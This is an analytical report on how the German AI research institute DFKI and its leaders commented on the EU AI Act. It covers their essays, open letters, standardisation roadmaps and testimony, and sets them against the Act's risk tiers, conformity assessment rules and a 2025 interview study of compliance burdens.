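# What DFKI and its leaders said about the EU AI Act

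## DFKI, its spokespeople and the making of the AI Act

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is a non-profit research company founded in 1988, with its registered office in Kaiserslautern. It does applied research in language technology, robotics, machine learning and related fields. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for artificial intelligence across the European Union. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Between those dates, several people who led DFKI or worked there took part in the debate, some under their own names and some through networks and committees. How much can be inferred about DFKI from their statements depends on each person's post and on whose behalf they spoke.

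### Ownership and money

DFKI is a public-private partnership, set up as a limited company whose shareholders include universities, research bodies and businesses. DFKI (2023) reported about 925 staff, 630 graduate students and more than 565 research projects in early 2023. Its shareholders then included the universities of Saarland, Bremen and Kaiserslautern-Landau, alongside Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel, SAP, Bosch, BMW and Volkswagen. Ferri Abolhassan, a Deutsche Telekom manager, chaired the supervisory board, and a state secretary from Saarland's economics ministry was vice chair. The states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen also had seats. DFKI's current *Company Profile* also lists seats for Lower Saxony and the federal government, which the research ministry represents.

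Most of DFKI's funding that can be traced is public. The German parliament, the Bundestag, keeps a register of organisations that lobby it or the federal government. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), DFKI's entry as of February 2024, lists 27 funders that each gave more than €20,000 in 2023, with grants totalling roughly €78 million. The federal research ministry gave €28.7 million, the economics ministry €19 million and the European Commission €10.1 million, while six federal states contributed about €11 million between them. Gifts from Google and Intel came to €150,000 at most. DFKI also earns money from contract work for industry, but the entry gives no figure for it.

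All the grants were for projects that DFKI had applied for. In a later entry, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), DFKI says that it has no institutional base funding and that its existence depends on winning projects.

An institute like DFKI knows the technology at first hand because it builds prototypes and sees what companies do with them. It also has competing interests in the rules. Its shareholders in 2023 included Google and Microsoft, which sell general-purpose models, and BMW, Airbus and the tractor maker John Deere, which make products that may contain regulated AI. DFKI has also worked on language models, in a publicly funded project called OpenGPT-X. Light rules would suit much of this work, but strict rules create demand for research into how to meet them. DFKI's *Vertrauenswürdige KI und Sprachtechnologie* ("Trustworthy AI and Language Technology"), a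 magazine issue from after the Act took effect, describes a DFKI project that develops test methods for medical AI. The project is part of a €32 million programme funded by the federal digital ministry.

These ties are a reason to read the comments carefully, but they are not evidence that a ministry or shareholder dictated any of them. DFKI's declared lobbying spending was also small, at between €20,001 and €30,000 in 2023.

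### From proposal to law

EU laws of this type start with a proposal from the Commission. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament each adopt a position on it. Negotiators for the three institutions then work out a common text in closed meetings known as trilogues.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission publishes its proposal |
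| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees its position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 8–9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the final text |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves the final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with its duties applying in stages |

The Act's text changed a good deal during the negotiations, above all on the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 38. Sitzung* (2023), the transcript of a hearing on generative AI held on 24 May 2023, records a comparison of three versions by Maximilian Funke-Kaiser, a Free Democrat member. He said that the Commission's proposal had not covered generative AI, that the Council wanted to let the Commission regulate it after the Act had passed, and that Parliament was moving towards detailed rules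 in the Act itself. Comments from early 2022 and late 2023 may therefore be about quite different laws, even if both refer to "the AI Act".

### What the Act's main terms mean

The Act takes a **risk-based approach**, in which duties depend on the harm that a use of AI could do. It bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring. Providers may sell high-risk systems, the next tier down, only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, or because it serves a purpose on the Act's own list, which includes hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Some other systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot, for instance, must make clear that the user is dealing with a machine. Most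 remaining uses face almost no new obligations.

A **conformity assessment** checks that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, the provider carries it out alone. Certain biometric systems may need an outside body, and AI in regulated products goes through the procedure that already applies to the product. At the May 2023 hearing, Catelijne Muller, president of ALLAI, argued against this reliance on self-assessment, saying that a third party should assess high-risk systems before they reach the market.

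The requirements are broad, and a **harmonised standard** is meant to turn them into something an engineer can work with. European standards bodies write it at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider's system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Providers don't have to use the standard, but those that don't must show compliance by other means.

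A **general-purpose AI model**, or GPAI model, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The final Act covers these models in their own chapter, separate from the risk tiers for systems. Their providers must, among other things, keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including model evaluations and incident reports. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. During the 2023 negotiations, people usually spoke of "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The two terms overlap heavily, but the final Act defines only "general-purpose AI model".

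### Who held which post

Antonio Krüger was DFKI's chief executive throughout the drafting of the AI Act. His predecessor was Jana Koehler, who is named as chief executive in DFKI's *Company Profile* for the 2019 Hannover Messe, an industrial trade fair, and again in issue 44 of the institute's magazine. The *Company Profile* in issue 45 names Krüger. Koehler therefore left the post before the Act was proposed, and anything she said as head of DFKI belongs to the earlier, more general discussion of AI ethics and regulation.

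Wolfgang Wahlster ran the institute before Koehler and later became its chief executive adviser. The post appears to have been more than honorary, since in February 2024 he was the only employee DFKI named in the lobby register as directly representing its interests to the Bundestag and the federal government.

By June 2026 the list of people with that task had grown to seven, including Krüger, Wahlster and two senior DFKI computer scientists, Andreas Dengel and Philipp Slusallek. The 2026 entry gives no titles for Dengel or Slusallek, and it cannot show what either was authorised to do for DFKI during the drafting years. Slusallek also co-founded CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, which made a submission on the Act.

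Kristian Kersting is the hardest to classify. He is a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt and also has a DFKI affiliation. The Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 71. Sitzung* (2024), which records his testimony to the research committee on 15 May 2024, lists only his university affiliation. In his opening statement, he called for national computing infrastructure for AI and mentioned that he was an investor in Aleph Alpha, a German developer of large models. Its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, had asked the digital committee a year earlier to keep regulation of AI as light as possible. Kersting's views on such models may well be sound, but readers should know about his ties to the university, DFKI and Aleph Alpha.

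### Whose position is it?

The strongest evidence of what DFKI thought would be a paper issued in its own name. No such paper on the AI Act turned up in the lobby register entries or the records of the two hearings. The February 2024 entry lists DFKI's field of interest only as "science, research and technology" and contains no position on the Act. According to the 2026 entry, DFKI's lobbying is not currently aimed at any specific law, but this doesn't show whether DFKI lobbied on the Act while it was being drafted.

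The register is also limited as evidence because DFKI first registered on 25 February 2022, ten months after the Commission's proposal, and because the register covers contacts with German federal politics, whereas the Act was made in Brussels. The German records cannot show whether DFKI filed its own comments in the Commission's 2021 consultation.

Signed articles and interviews carry the next most weight, but they commit the person who signs. Krüger's personal views are harder to separate from DFKI's than the others' are, because he is one of two managing directors entitled to represent the company. Readers of his 2022 essay on the Act would reasonably have taken him to be speaking as its head. Even so, an essay does not need a supervisory board vote, and a board that includes Google, SAP and several state governments might not have agreed on one. The safest wording is "Krüger argued",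 with a note that he was chief executive at the time. The same applies to his bylined contributions to the institute's magazine. In the issue on trustworthy AI, he writes that current technology meets the Act's requirements only to a limited extent. The law was already in force by then, so the remark does not show what he wanted from the negotiators.

Testimony by an employee commits DFKI even less, though a reader could easily mistake Christian Kellermann's testimony at the May 2023 hearing for DFKI's position. The chair introduced him as a professor at a Berlin university of applied sciences and a senior researcher at DFKI. His written statement, *Anwendungsmöglichkeiten von Foundation Models und Auswirkungen auf Arbeit und Beschäftigung*, lists both affiliations and a third, an institute for the history and future of work. It deals mostly with jobs, but towards the end Kellermann (2023)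 asks for a risk assessment in the AI Act that distinguishes between uses. In education, for example, he would count it as low risk when a teacher uses generative AI to help prepare course material and takes responsibility for the result. He thinks chatbot advice and automatic grading deserve a more critical look.

The final Act is close to Kellermann's statement on grading. Its high-risk list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes but not those that help write course material. But the Commission's 2021 proposal had already listed student assessment as high-risk, so the similarity isn't evidence that his statement changed anything. Nothing in the statement suggests that he was speaking for DFKI.

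CLAIRE's submission on the Act represents the position of the network, and it had to be acceptable to member laboratories from many countries. Slusallek's role ties CLAIRE to DFKI, though perhaps less firmly than one might expect. DFKI's February 2024 register entry lists 48 memberships, even one in the association that runs the Japanese garden in Kaiserslautern, but does not list CLAIRE. The submission can show which ideas were current among researchers close to DFKI, but not that DFKI endorsed each of them.

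Committee documents are weaker evidence still, because members negotiate the wording and no single member is responsible for the whole text. One example is the German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence, which Wahlster helped to produce and the standards bodies DIN and DKE issued. DFKI also had a more direct link to standard-setting, since its listed memberships include DIN's committee for information technology and the European standards institute ETSI. Aljoscha Burchardt, DFKI's deputy spokesperson, sat as an expert on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry into AI, according to *Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz GmbH*, a page on the German learning platform KI-Campus. That commission finished its work before the Act was proposed, and its report expresses the commission's view, not necessarily DFKI's.

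## Risk classification and the burden on European developers

Krüger set out his view of the AI Act most fully in a two-page essay in June 2022, fourteen months after the Commission published its proposal. He welcomed rules for high-risk AI but warned against too many of them. He based both positions on the idea that people can trust a tool if they can judge what it produces and stop it.

### The argument of the 2022 essay

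In *KI-Standort Deutschland*, part of an AI issue of the business supplement *Handelsblatt Journal*, Krüger (2022) compared AI to electricity. Most people know little about power stations, he wrote, but they can use a hairdryer because they know what hairstyle they want and how to handle the device. They also know that sockets are dangerous, so young families childproof them. Similarly, nobody needs to understand neural networks to use AI, but users need to be able to judge whether the tool is fit for the job.

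Krüger's main example was dictation software. Users know what they said, so they can check the text and correct or discard it. He called this having a human in the loop, meaning a person who can approve or veto a result. Most users don't care how the phone produced the text, and he thought they didn't have to.

A self-driving car is different because it can't wait for an answer. It steers and brakes by itself, and its passengers have to trust it blindly. Krüger compared them to train passengers, who trust the driver to be competent and alert. But a train driver would usually be the first victim of a crash and so has a selfish reason to avoid one, whereas a machine has no concept of self-interest.

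From this he concluded that AI systems should be transparent. He argued that people can form realistic expectations of a tool only if they can say what makes it succeed and how it reaches its result. An opaque system keeps them from learning by experience. In his view, the AI Act was therefore "really good news" for Europe as long as it made developers more transparent and so protected users. If it unduly narrowed the room innovation needs, it would be "a real disaster" for Europe's knowledge economy and its young AI industry.

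The step from control to transparency is the weakest part of the argument. Users who can check a dictated text themselves have little need to know how the software works. Passengers in a self-driving car do need some assurance, but an explanation of the car's decisions would come too late to help them. Testing the car before it goes on the road would help more. Krüger came close to saying this when he asked researchers to build systems with a guaranteed level of performance, and his examples support that demand better than a general duty of transparency.

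He also did not explain how to tell when regulation becomes overregulation. In the essay, he did not identify any article of the draft that went too far or estimate the costs. A reader could have agreed with all of it and wanted either a stricter or a looser law.

Krüger saw European data protection as a model of successful regulation. He said it had started out ambitious and had since fulfilled many hopes, and he expected transparent AI to become a similar advantage for Europe. The example is surprising from someone worried about overregulation, since businesses often complain that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) overregulates them.

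His requests to lawmakers were fairly general. He wanted them to avoid obstructing future inventions that could solve present problems, to be realistic about how long progress takes, and to give scientists clear targets and attractive competitions. He also called on companies to stop advertising functions before their products could deliver them. DFKI publicised the essay on its website as *Transparent AI as a success factor for the EU* (2022) and described it as a guest article by its chief executive, tied to a Handelsblatt conference on AI.

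Some of these ideas go back to a November 2020 interview with Krüger, collected in Meinungsbarometer.info's *Europa will Künstliche Intelligenzen stärker regulieren* (2021). He rejected a general "AI TÜV", named after the German inspection bodies that test cars. He said checks should depend on the context and area of use, and that an online shop's book or music recommendations could not do enough damage to justify them. The Commission proposed a similar risk-based approach in April 2021. Krüger thought existing liability law was broadly sufficient, though it might need changes for medical technology. He also expected strict EU rules to spread abroad, because global companies had found it cheaper to apply much of the GDPR in other regions than to build a separate solution for each market.

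In the interview, Krüger said "we at DFKI" when he backed human-centred AI, a position few people would disagree with. He used "I personally" when he said that no ethical requirements were necessary beyond human dignity and the values of the German constitution and the EU, so he was not speaking for the institute on that point.

### Dictation software and self-driving cars under the Act

Krüger did not assign his two examples to the draft's risk tiers, so the comparison that follows is this report's own analysis.

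For uses on the high-risk list, classification under the Act depends on a system's "intended purpose". The 2021 draft, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reproduces alongside Italy's comments, defined this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation show what that use is. The final Act has nearly the same definition.

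Dictating a text message is not on the high-risk list. But if a company builds the same speech recogniser into a product that scores job interviews, the recogniser becomes part of a high-risk system, even with unchanged code, because hiring is on the list. Krüger's reason for trusting dictation no longer applies either, because the speaker is now the applicant and the user is the employer, who may not notice that the software has misheard an unusual accent. This use calls for more caution whether the test is based on control or on purpose.

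The final Act also exempts systems on the list that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and its recitals mention speech processing as one example. Software that only transcribes an interview could therefore fall outside the high-risk tier, unless it also profiles people.

The two tests give different results when one person has a veto but someone else bears the harm. A recruiter can reject a computer's ranking of applicants, so there is a human in the loop. The Act still treats the ranking software as high-risk, because the applicants may miss out on a job and have no veto. Human oversight is one of the requirements for such a system and does not move it into a lower tier.

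| System | Can the user judge the result and stop it? | Treatment under the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Dictation of a text message | Yes | Almost no new duties |
| Spam filter that deletes messages unseen | No | Almost no new duties |
| Software that ranks applicants for a recruiter | Yes, at least formally | High-risk |
| Self-driving car | No | High-risk, but vehicle law sets the requirements |

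Self-driving cars, Krüger's example of lost control, fell mostly outside the draft. Article 2(2) listed eight EU laws on vehicles, ships, railways and aviation, including Regulation 2018/858 on the approval of motor vehicles and Regulation 2019/2144 on their safety. For high-risk AI in products under those laws, only Article 84 of the draft would apply, which covered the Commission's reviews of the Act. Other articles obliged the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it later wrote technical rules under the vehicle laws. The final Act keeps this arrangement, though a few more of its articles apply directly.

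Self-driving cars were still regulated under vehicle law. In August 2022, two months after the essay, the Commission issued rules under Regulation 2019/2144 for approving fully automated vehicles. Krüger knew that vehicle law mattered, since he had said in 2020 that autonomous cars would of course go through the TÜV. But the essay moves straight from the car to the AI Act, so a reader could easily conclude that the Act would be the law that made such cars safe.

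In the essay, Krüger was explaining when people can reasonably trust a tool. He never suggested replacing the draft's list with a test of user control, so it would be unfair to treat the essay as a failed proposal for classifying AI. His 2020 remarks about context and expected damage are a better guide to how he would have classified systems.

The Act's approach also has a weakness because the provider describes the product's purpose. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, found that some companies were already presenting their products in ways that reduced their apparent exposure to the law. They interviewed Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, which sells a tool for writing doctors' letters, similar to Krüger's dictation software. Soeder said that the tool only supports documentation and is not a medical device. Even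 so, customers were asking Tiplu to promise that it met all legal requirements that might apply, now and in future, which suggests that a low-risk product can create compliance work before any authority asks about it.

### From a warning to an open letter

In August 2022 Krüger discussed the Act again with a journalist at Table.Media, a news service for professionals. According to the public summary of Visser's *Antonio Krüger* (2022), he thought the Act could make Europe a global pioneer but saw room for improvement. The headline quotes him as saying that regulation must not stifle innovation. The interview is behind a paywall, and the summary doesn't name the improvements he wanted, so it adds little to the essay beyond confirming that he held both views.

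He went further in June 2023, when he signed the open letter *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) with more than 150 others, most of them business leaders. The letter warned that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The signatories objected mainly to Parliament's newly adopted text on foundation models, which they said would impose disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks. They did not deny that generative AI needed regulation, but they wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert EU body that could adapt them quickly.

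The German version says such regulation will "very probably" lead innovative companies to move their activities out of Europe and investors to withdraw. The English version, *Artificial Intelligence*, says only that it "could". Both carry Krüger's name, so it would be risky to attribute the stronger forecast to him without mentioning the weaker one. Neither version gives evidence for its forecast.

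The letter is much more critical than the essay, but Krüger had not necessarily changed his mind, because the text of the Act had changed. The Commission's proposal, which he had welcomed in 2022, had no comparable rules for foundation models. The list of signatories names him as DFKI's chief executive, which makes the letter his most prominent intervention as head of the institute. His signature does not show that the shareholders or the supervisory board had agreed to the letter. Other signatories included the chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, one of whose managers chaired DFKI's board, and the chairman of Airbus, a DFKI shareholder.

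### CLAIRE's submission of 2021

Researchers close to DFKI had objected to the balance of the draft much earlier. In its 2021 feedback to the Commission, the CLAIRE network supported the aim of protecting citizens while making room for investment and innovation, but concluded that the proposed regulation would not deliver its intended benefits and would create "downsides of serious concern". CLAIRE identified five major issues and twelve specific concerns, and made fourteen recommendations.

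CLAIRE's submission also covered the coordinated plan on AI, the Commission's programme for investment and joint action with the member states. CLAIRE thought that the funding was too low for the leadership Europe wanted and that Europe risked falling further behind. As a network of laboratories, CLAIRE has an obvious interest in more research funding, though that doesn't make it wrong about the amount. The public summary of the submission leaves out the individual issues and recommendations, so it doesn't show whether CLAIRE opposed a particular article or wanted a particular use taken off the high-risk list.

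CLAIRE had viewed the Commission's plans much more favourably a year before. AIhub's *CLAIRE endorses EU plan for AI and makes 10 key recommendations* (2020) reported that the network largely endorsed the Commission's white paper, the policy document that preceded the proposal. In a statement on DFKI's website, *CLAIRE welcomes new EU plan*, the Delft philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven, one of CLAIRE's experts on ethics, strongly agreed with the risk-based approach and praised the Commission for wanting to leave room for future developments. CLAIRE's 2021 summary does not reject risk tiers as such, so the network seems to have turned against the way the Commission carried out the idea.

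Slusallek held a senior post in CLAIRE throughout. CLAIRE lists him as vice-chair of the board and director of strategy from January 2020, when he was also executive director of DFKI's Saarbrücken site. DFKI was a founding institution and has hosted CLAIRE's German office since 2019, so the two are more closely tied than DFKI's lobby register entry, which omits CLAIRE, suggests. Slides from a September 2021 meeting, CLAIRE (2021), still describe Slusallek as director of strategy, with Holger Hoos of Leiden University as chair. Slusallek presumably knew of the submission and accepted it, but neither the summary nor CLAIRE's list of *Important Documents* (2023) names an author, so it is unclear whether he wrote any of it.

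### Has the Act held back European developers?

Krüger, CLAIRE and the signatories of the open letter were making predictions. In 2025 Hacker, Kilian and Costas asked companies and civil society groups about their experience. They carried out 15 semi-structured interviews in September and October and held a workshop with 15 participants in October. They chose the participants to cover different sectors and sizes of organisation. The interviewees included people from SAP, BMW, the online bank N26 and the translation company DeepL, as well as small firms and digital rights groups. Two researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes.

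Companies criticised parts of the Act, including its documentation duties and its broad definition of high-risk systems, and complained that it overlapped with other laws. Hacker and colleagues describe the EU's digital legislation as a "dense web" of rules that overlap and sometimes contradict each other, and their interviewees gave many examples. N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German rules on bank risk management at about 90 percent. SAP expected to have to report the same incident under the AI Act, the Data Act and cybersecurity law. A group representing small digital firms pointed out that the AI Act requires checks for bias, while the GDPR restricts the use of the sensitive data that such checks often need.

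That last example is awkward for Krüger's essay, which presented the data protection law as a success. By 2025, that law had become one of the laws that made the AI Act hard to follow.

The study is a limited test of the innovation claim. Fifteen interviews can reveal the kinds of problems companies have, but are too few to establish how common each one is or rank them reliably. The study also has no comparison with similar firms outside the EU. The high-risk duties did not yet apply when the interviews took place, so many answers were about companies' preparations and expectations.

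Hacker is a law professor at the European University Viadrina, where Costas is a professor of management, and Kilian has headed CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association gave the researchers access to its networks. The association had itself warned of "disproportionate compliance costs" in *Towards the finish line* (2023), and its two leaders and Hacker had signed the same open letter as Krüger. If these ties influenced the study, they probably made it harsher on the Act, so the broad support it reports for the Act's aims is somewhat more believable.

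The interviews contain evidence for Krüger's worry. Some companies avoided high-risk uses even when they lost business as a result, and some customers put off buying AI because they didn't know what was legal. Product development took longer. Small firms were affected most, because they couldn't afford legal departments and often gave the compliance work to engineers who already had other jobs. Some clients preferred large providers, which they assumed were more likely to comply, so the law could strengthen the powerful technology companies it was partly intended to restrain.

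The testimony is mixed, even within a single company. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the recruitment software firm Empion, said that the requirements were "by no means unfeasible" and that her company had always considered documentation part of good engineering. But she also called compliance "virtually impossible" for smaller companies. Perhaps the Act requires what a careful developer would do anyway, but takes too long to read and interpret.

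In a written statement for a Bundestag hearing on the Act in September 2022, the technology critic Jürgen Geuter argued that the burden would fall mainly on providers in high-risk areas and would not be significant for other AI companies. He therefore expected a rather small effect on Europe's competitiveness, but warned that such forecasts are uncertain. The Act's risk tiers support his reasoning, but the 2025 interviews suggest he underestimated how much uncertainty would affect firms whose products were probably not high-risk.

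A more basic objection to Krüger's warning is that regulation and innovation aren't opposites. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, makes this argument, citing aviation and medicines as industries that benefit from strict rules. It also cites the Act's help for small firms and its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out systems under an authority's supervision. The analogies with aviation and medicines make the argument plausible but don't show that the AI Act itself helps innovation. Krüger would probably have accepted the general point, since he expected transparency rules to give European products an advantage.

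Hacker, Kilian and Costas propose reducing the overlap by treating more products the way the Act treats cars. Medical devices and other regulated products would leave the Act's direct scope, and lawmakers would add AI requirements to each sector's own rules. Any sector that missed an August 2028 deadline would come back under the Act. This would spare companies a second set of procedures, but people's protection would depend on how well lawmakers updated each law. The authors acknowledge that their proposals also draw on their own judgement and may go beyond what the interviewees said.

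### The opposite criticism

While CLAIRE worried that the Act could harm innovation, civil society groups told the Commission that the draft protected people too little. AlgorithmWatch's *Draft AI Act*, a summary of the Berlin organisation's submission, warned of the "self-defeating potential" of the risk-based approach. Because the Act would harmonise rules across the EU, member states might lose the right to set stricter ones, and some systems could face less scrutiny than before. AlgorithmWatch wanted an impact assessment for every automated decision-making system, so that risk would be decided case by case. It also asked for outside oversight of conformity assessments and affordable ways to challenge automated decisions.

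EDRi (2021), a network of European digital rights groups, raised similar concerns about fundamental rights that August. In October the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Parliament in *A serious loophole in Europe’s draft AI Regulation?* (2021) that the high-risk category was too narrow.

AlgorithmWatch and Krüger agreed that a system's effect matters more than its technology, but they disagreed about what to do when that effect is not yet known. Krüger would not have required a formal check for every system, because most could do little harm. AlgorithmWatch essentially replied that someone has to look at a system before calling it harmless. Its proposal would catch dangerous uses missing from the list, but it would also create paperwork for many trivial ones, which would burden small developers most.

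Krüger had been closer to these groups on one point than his 2022 essay suggests. In the 2020 interview he said that every citizen must be able to understand and object to decisions made autonomously by a machine, which would cover rejected job applicants as well as recruiters. The Commission's draft gave affected people no such right. The final Act lets them ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, and it requires public bodies and some private users of such systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before using them.

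## Technical standards and conformity assessment

The Act states most of its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires them to be robust, meaning they should cope with errors, faults and inconsistencies, but it sets no test or pass mark. Wahlster wanted standards to supply such details and certificates to show that a product meets those standards. DFKI later began developing its own test methods.

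### From a legal requirement to a test

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026), a paper on putting the Act into practice, argues that a robustness requirement needs fault models, test suites and acceptance criteria. For an app that judges from a photograph whether a mole is likely to be skin cancer, the fault model would list what can go wrong with a picture, such as blur, poor light or hair across the mole. The test suite would contain pictures with those faults. The acceptance criterion would limit how much worse the app may do on them than on clean pictures, perhaps to two more missed cancers in every hundred. The developer would also have to document the test well enough for someone else to repeat it.

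A company can devise such a test alone, but it gains legal weight only through a longer process. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* describe the main steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies. Its request for the AI Act covers ten topics, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.
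2. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, called JTC 21, drafts the standard. National standards bodies comment and vote on it, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
3. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. For some other laws it hires consultants to vet drafts, but here it does the work itself. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. The provider builds and tests its system as the standard prescribes, and the system goes through a conformity assessment.
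5. Authorities then presume that the system meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

An authority can still act against the mole app if it misses too many cancers, but the authority has to prove the breach. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a robustness standard would not show that the company had trained the app on suitable data.

### Who checks a high-risk system

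Krüger's 2022 essay could give the impression that all high-risk systems must be certified. He came closer to saying so in his editorial for DFKI's 2024 magazine issue on trustworthy AI, where he wrote that every high-risk application undergoes a "Prüfung" (a check or examination) before use. That is true only if "Prüfung" includes checks that companies carry out on themselves.

In a self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, reviews its technical documentation, and checks that the product matches it. The provider can then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark without an outside review of the system.

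The alternative is an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Its staff inspect the quality management system and the documentation. They can also examine the training and test data, ask for more tests and refuse a certificate.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses outside biometrics, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The provider |
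| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications, in which case it may choose |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| AI in cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | Whoever the sector's law requires; the Act's procedure does not apply |

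The European Union confirmed the narrow role of outside bodies in July 2026, when it amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. According to the Omnibus's recitals, among the uses on the Act's own list, only biometric systems currently involve an outside body. Some product laws also let manufacturers assess their own goods without an outside body if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but the manufacturer must then also apply standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

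A missing standard therefore affects some companies more than others. A company that makes hiring software assesses its own product with or without a standard, but without one it has to work out for itself what "robust" means. A company that makes emotion recognition software, the example in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), cannot certify its own product until standards or Commission specifications exist and it applies them in full.

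The drawback of leaving so much to providers is that companies have a reason to pass their own products. According to the Act's recitals, the arrangement suits an initial phase because professional certifiers know more about product safety than about risks such as unfair hiring. That is a sensible reason to limit outside certification at first, but it becomes weaker as certifiers gain experience with AI.

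### The Standardization Roadmap

The most detailed comments on standards by anyone near the top of DFKI are in the second edition of DIN and DKE's *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It names two publishers, Wahlster, then DFKI's chief executive adviser, and Christoph Winterhalter, who chaired DIN's executive board. The federal economics ministry commissioned it. More than 570 experts worked on it in nine groups between January and December 2022, and they identified 116 needs for standards. A high-level coordination group and the leaders of the nine groups then agreed on six recommendations by consensus:

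- a conformity assessment and certification programme for all kinds of AI;
- data infrastructure and standards for data quality;
- attention to the people involved at every stage of a system's life;
- rules for assessing medical systems that keep learning after their release;
- best practice and safety assurance for AI in transport;
- common data standards and modelling techniques for efficient, sustainable AI.

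The experts broadly welcomed the draft Act. They thought that common European rules would bring legal certainty, and that the risk-based approach could limit dangers while helping low-risk products reach the market. But they found the draft's definition of AI too broad and some high-risk requirements unclear. They also objected that makers of medical devices might have to satisfy two laws and deal with two notified bodies, and that short transition periods could overload those bodies.

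DIN and DKE overstated the role of outside bodies in conformity assessment. They wrote that the provider of any system on the high-risk list would need a notified body if it did not fully apply harmonised standards, or if none existed. Under Article 43 of the Commission's draft, this was true only of the biometric systems on the list. Providers of the other systems would assess themselves, with or without harmonised standards.

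The first recommendation rests on a similar misreading. The draft required conformity assessments, but DIN and DKE said it required a marketable certification programme that would work for every application. A hospital or an employer might still want independent evidence about a product even where the law accepts the manufacturer's own assessment, and that may be a good reason for a voluntary general programme. But the experts presented the programme as a legal necessity.

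They also had a stake in the answer. They wanted the federal government to pay for the programme and to put the national standards organisations and the Federal Office for Information Security in charge of it. Part of the money would go to research on uncertainty in neural networks, explainability and the certification of test tools. These are reasonable subjects, and institutes such as DFKI would be natural applicants for the grants.

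Wahlster's own views are easiest to find in the foreword he signed with Winterhalter. They wrote that standards, and certificates based on them, give companies legal certainty and make investments more secure. Harmonised standards can do this because they carry a legal presumption of conformity, which a private certificate lacks, however good its tests are.

The two men also hoped that standards would make the often critical public debate about AI risks more objective, so that business leaders would invest more. Standards can help people compare products by their error rates, but people would still have to decide how many missed cancers are acceptable and whether the police should use face recognition at all. Better measurements might also show that some critics were right, which would be unlikely to encourage investment.

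In their foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter also called for easier access to data and said nobody should block it in a way that hinders innovation. The committee's second recommendation is more specific and less confrontational. In it, the committee asks for public support for collections of well-described data and for standards to judge their quality. Someone could support that and still oppose loosening data protection law, so the foreword's broader demand can be attributed only to Wahlster and Winterhalter.

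Jana Koehler, DFKI's former chief executive, sat on the steering group for the first edition, which appeared in November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

### DFKI's own test methods

DFKI's main project on testing AI, MISSION KI, began too late to count as a contribution to the drafting debate. The federal digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced the programme, which is to develop quality and testing standards, in November 2023, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). acatech, the German academy of engineering, leads it. Negotiators reached political agreement on the Act less than two weeks after the announcement.

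DFKI's part in it is a project in Kaiserslautern called TrustifAI. According to the project page, DFKI's *TrustifAI*, researchers there develop quality criteria and test methods for a voluntary minimum standard, particularly for high-risk applications. They are trying the methods out on five uses in medicine and healthcare:

- detecting skin cancer in close-up images of the skin;
- spotting possible problems before doctors insert a breathing tube;
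- supporting decisions about tumour treatment;
- forecasting demand for ambulances;
- training therapists in psychotherapy clinics.

The Act could treat the system in the last item very differently depending on its stated purpose. In its magazine, DFKI describes the same use as improving treatment plans for psychiatric patients. Software that recommends treatment may well be a medical device, while a training aid for therapists probably isn't.

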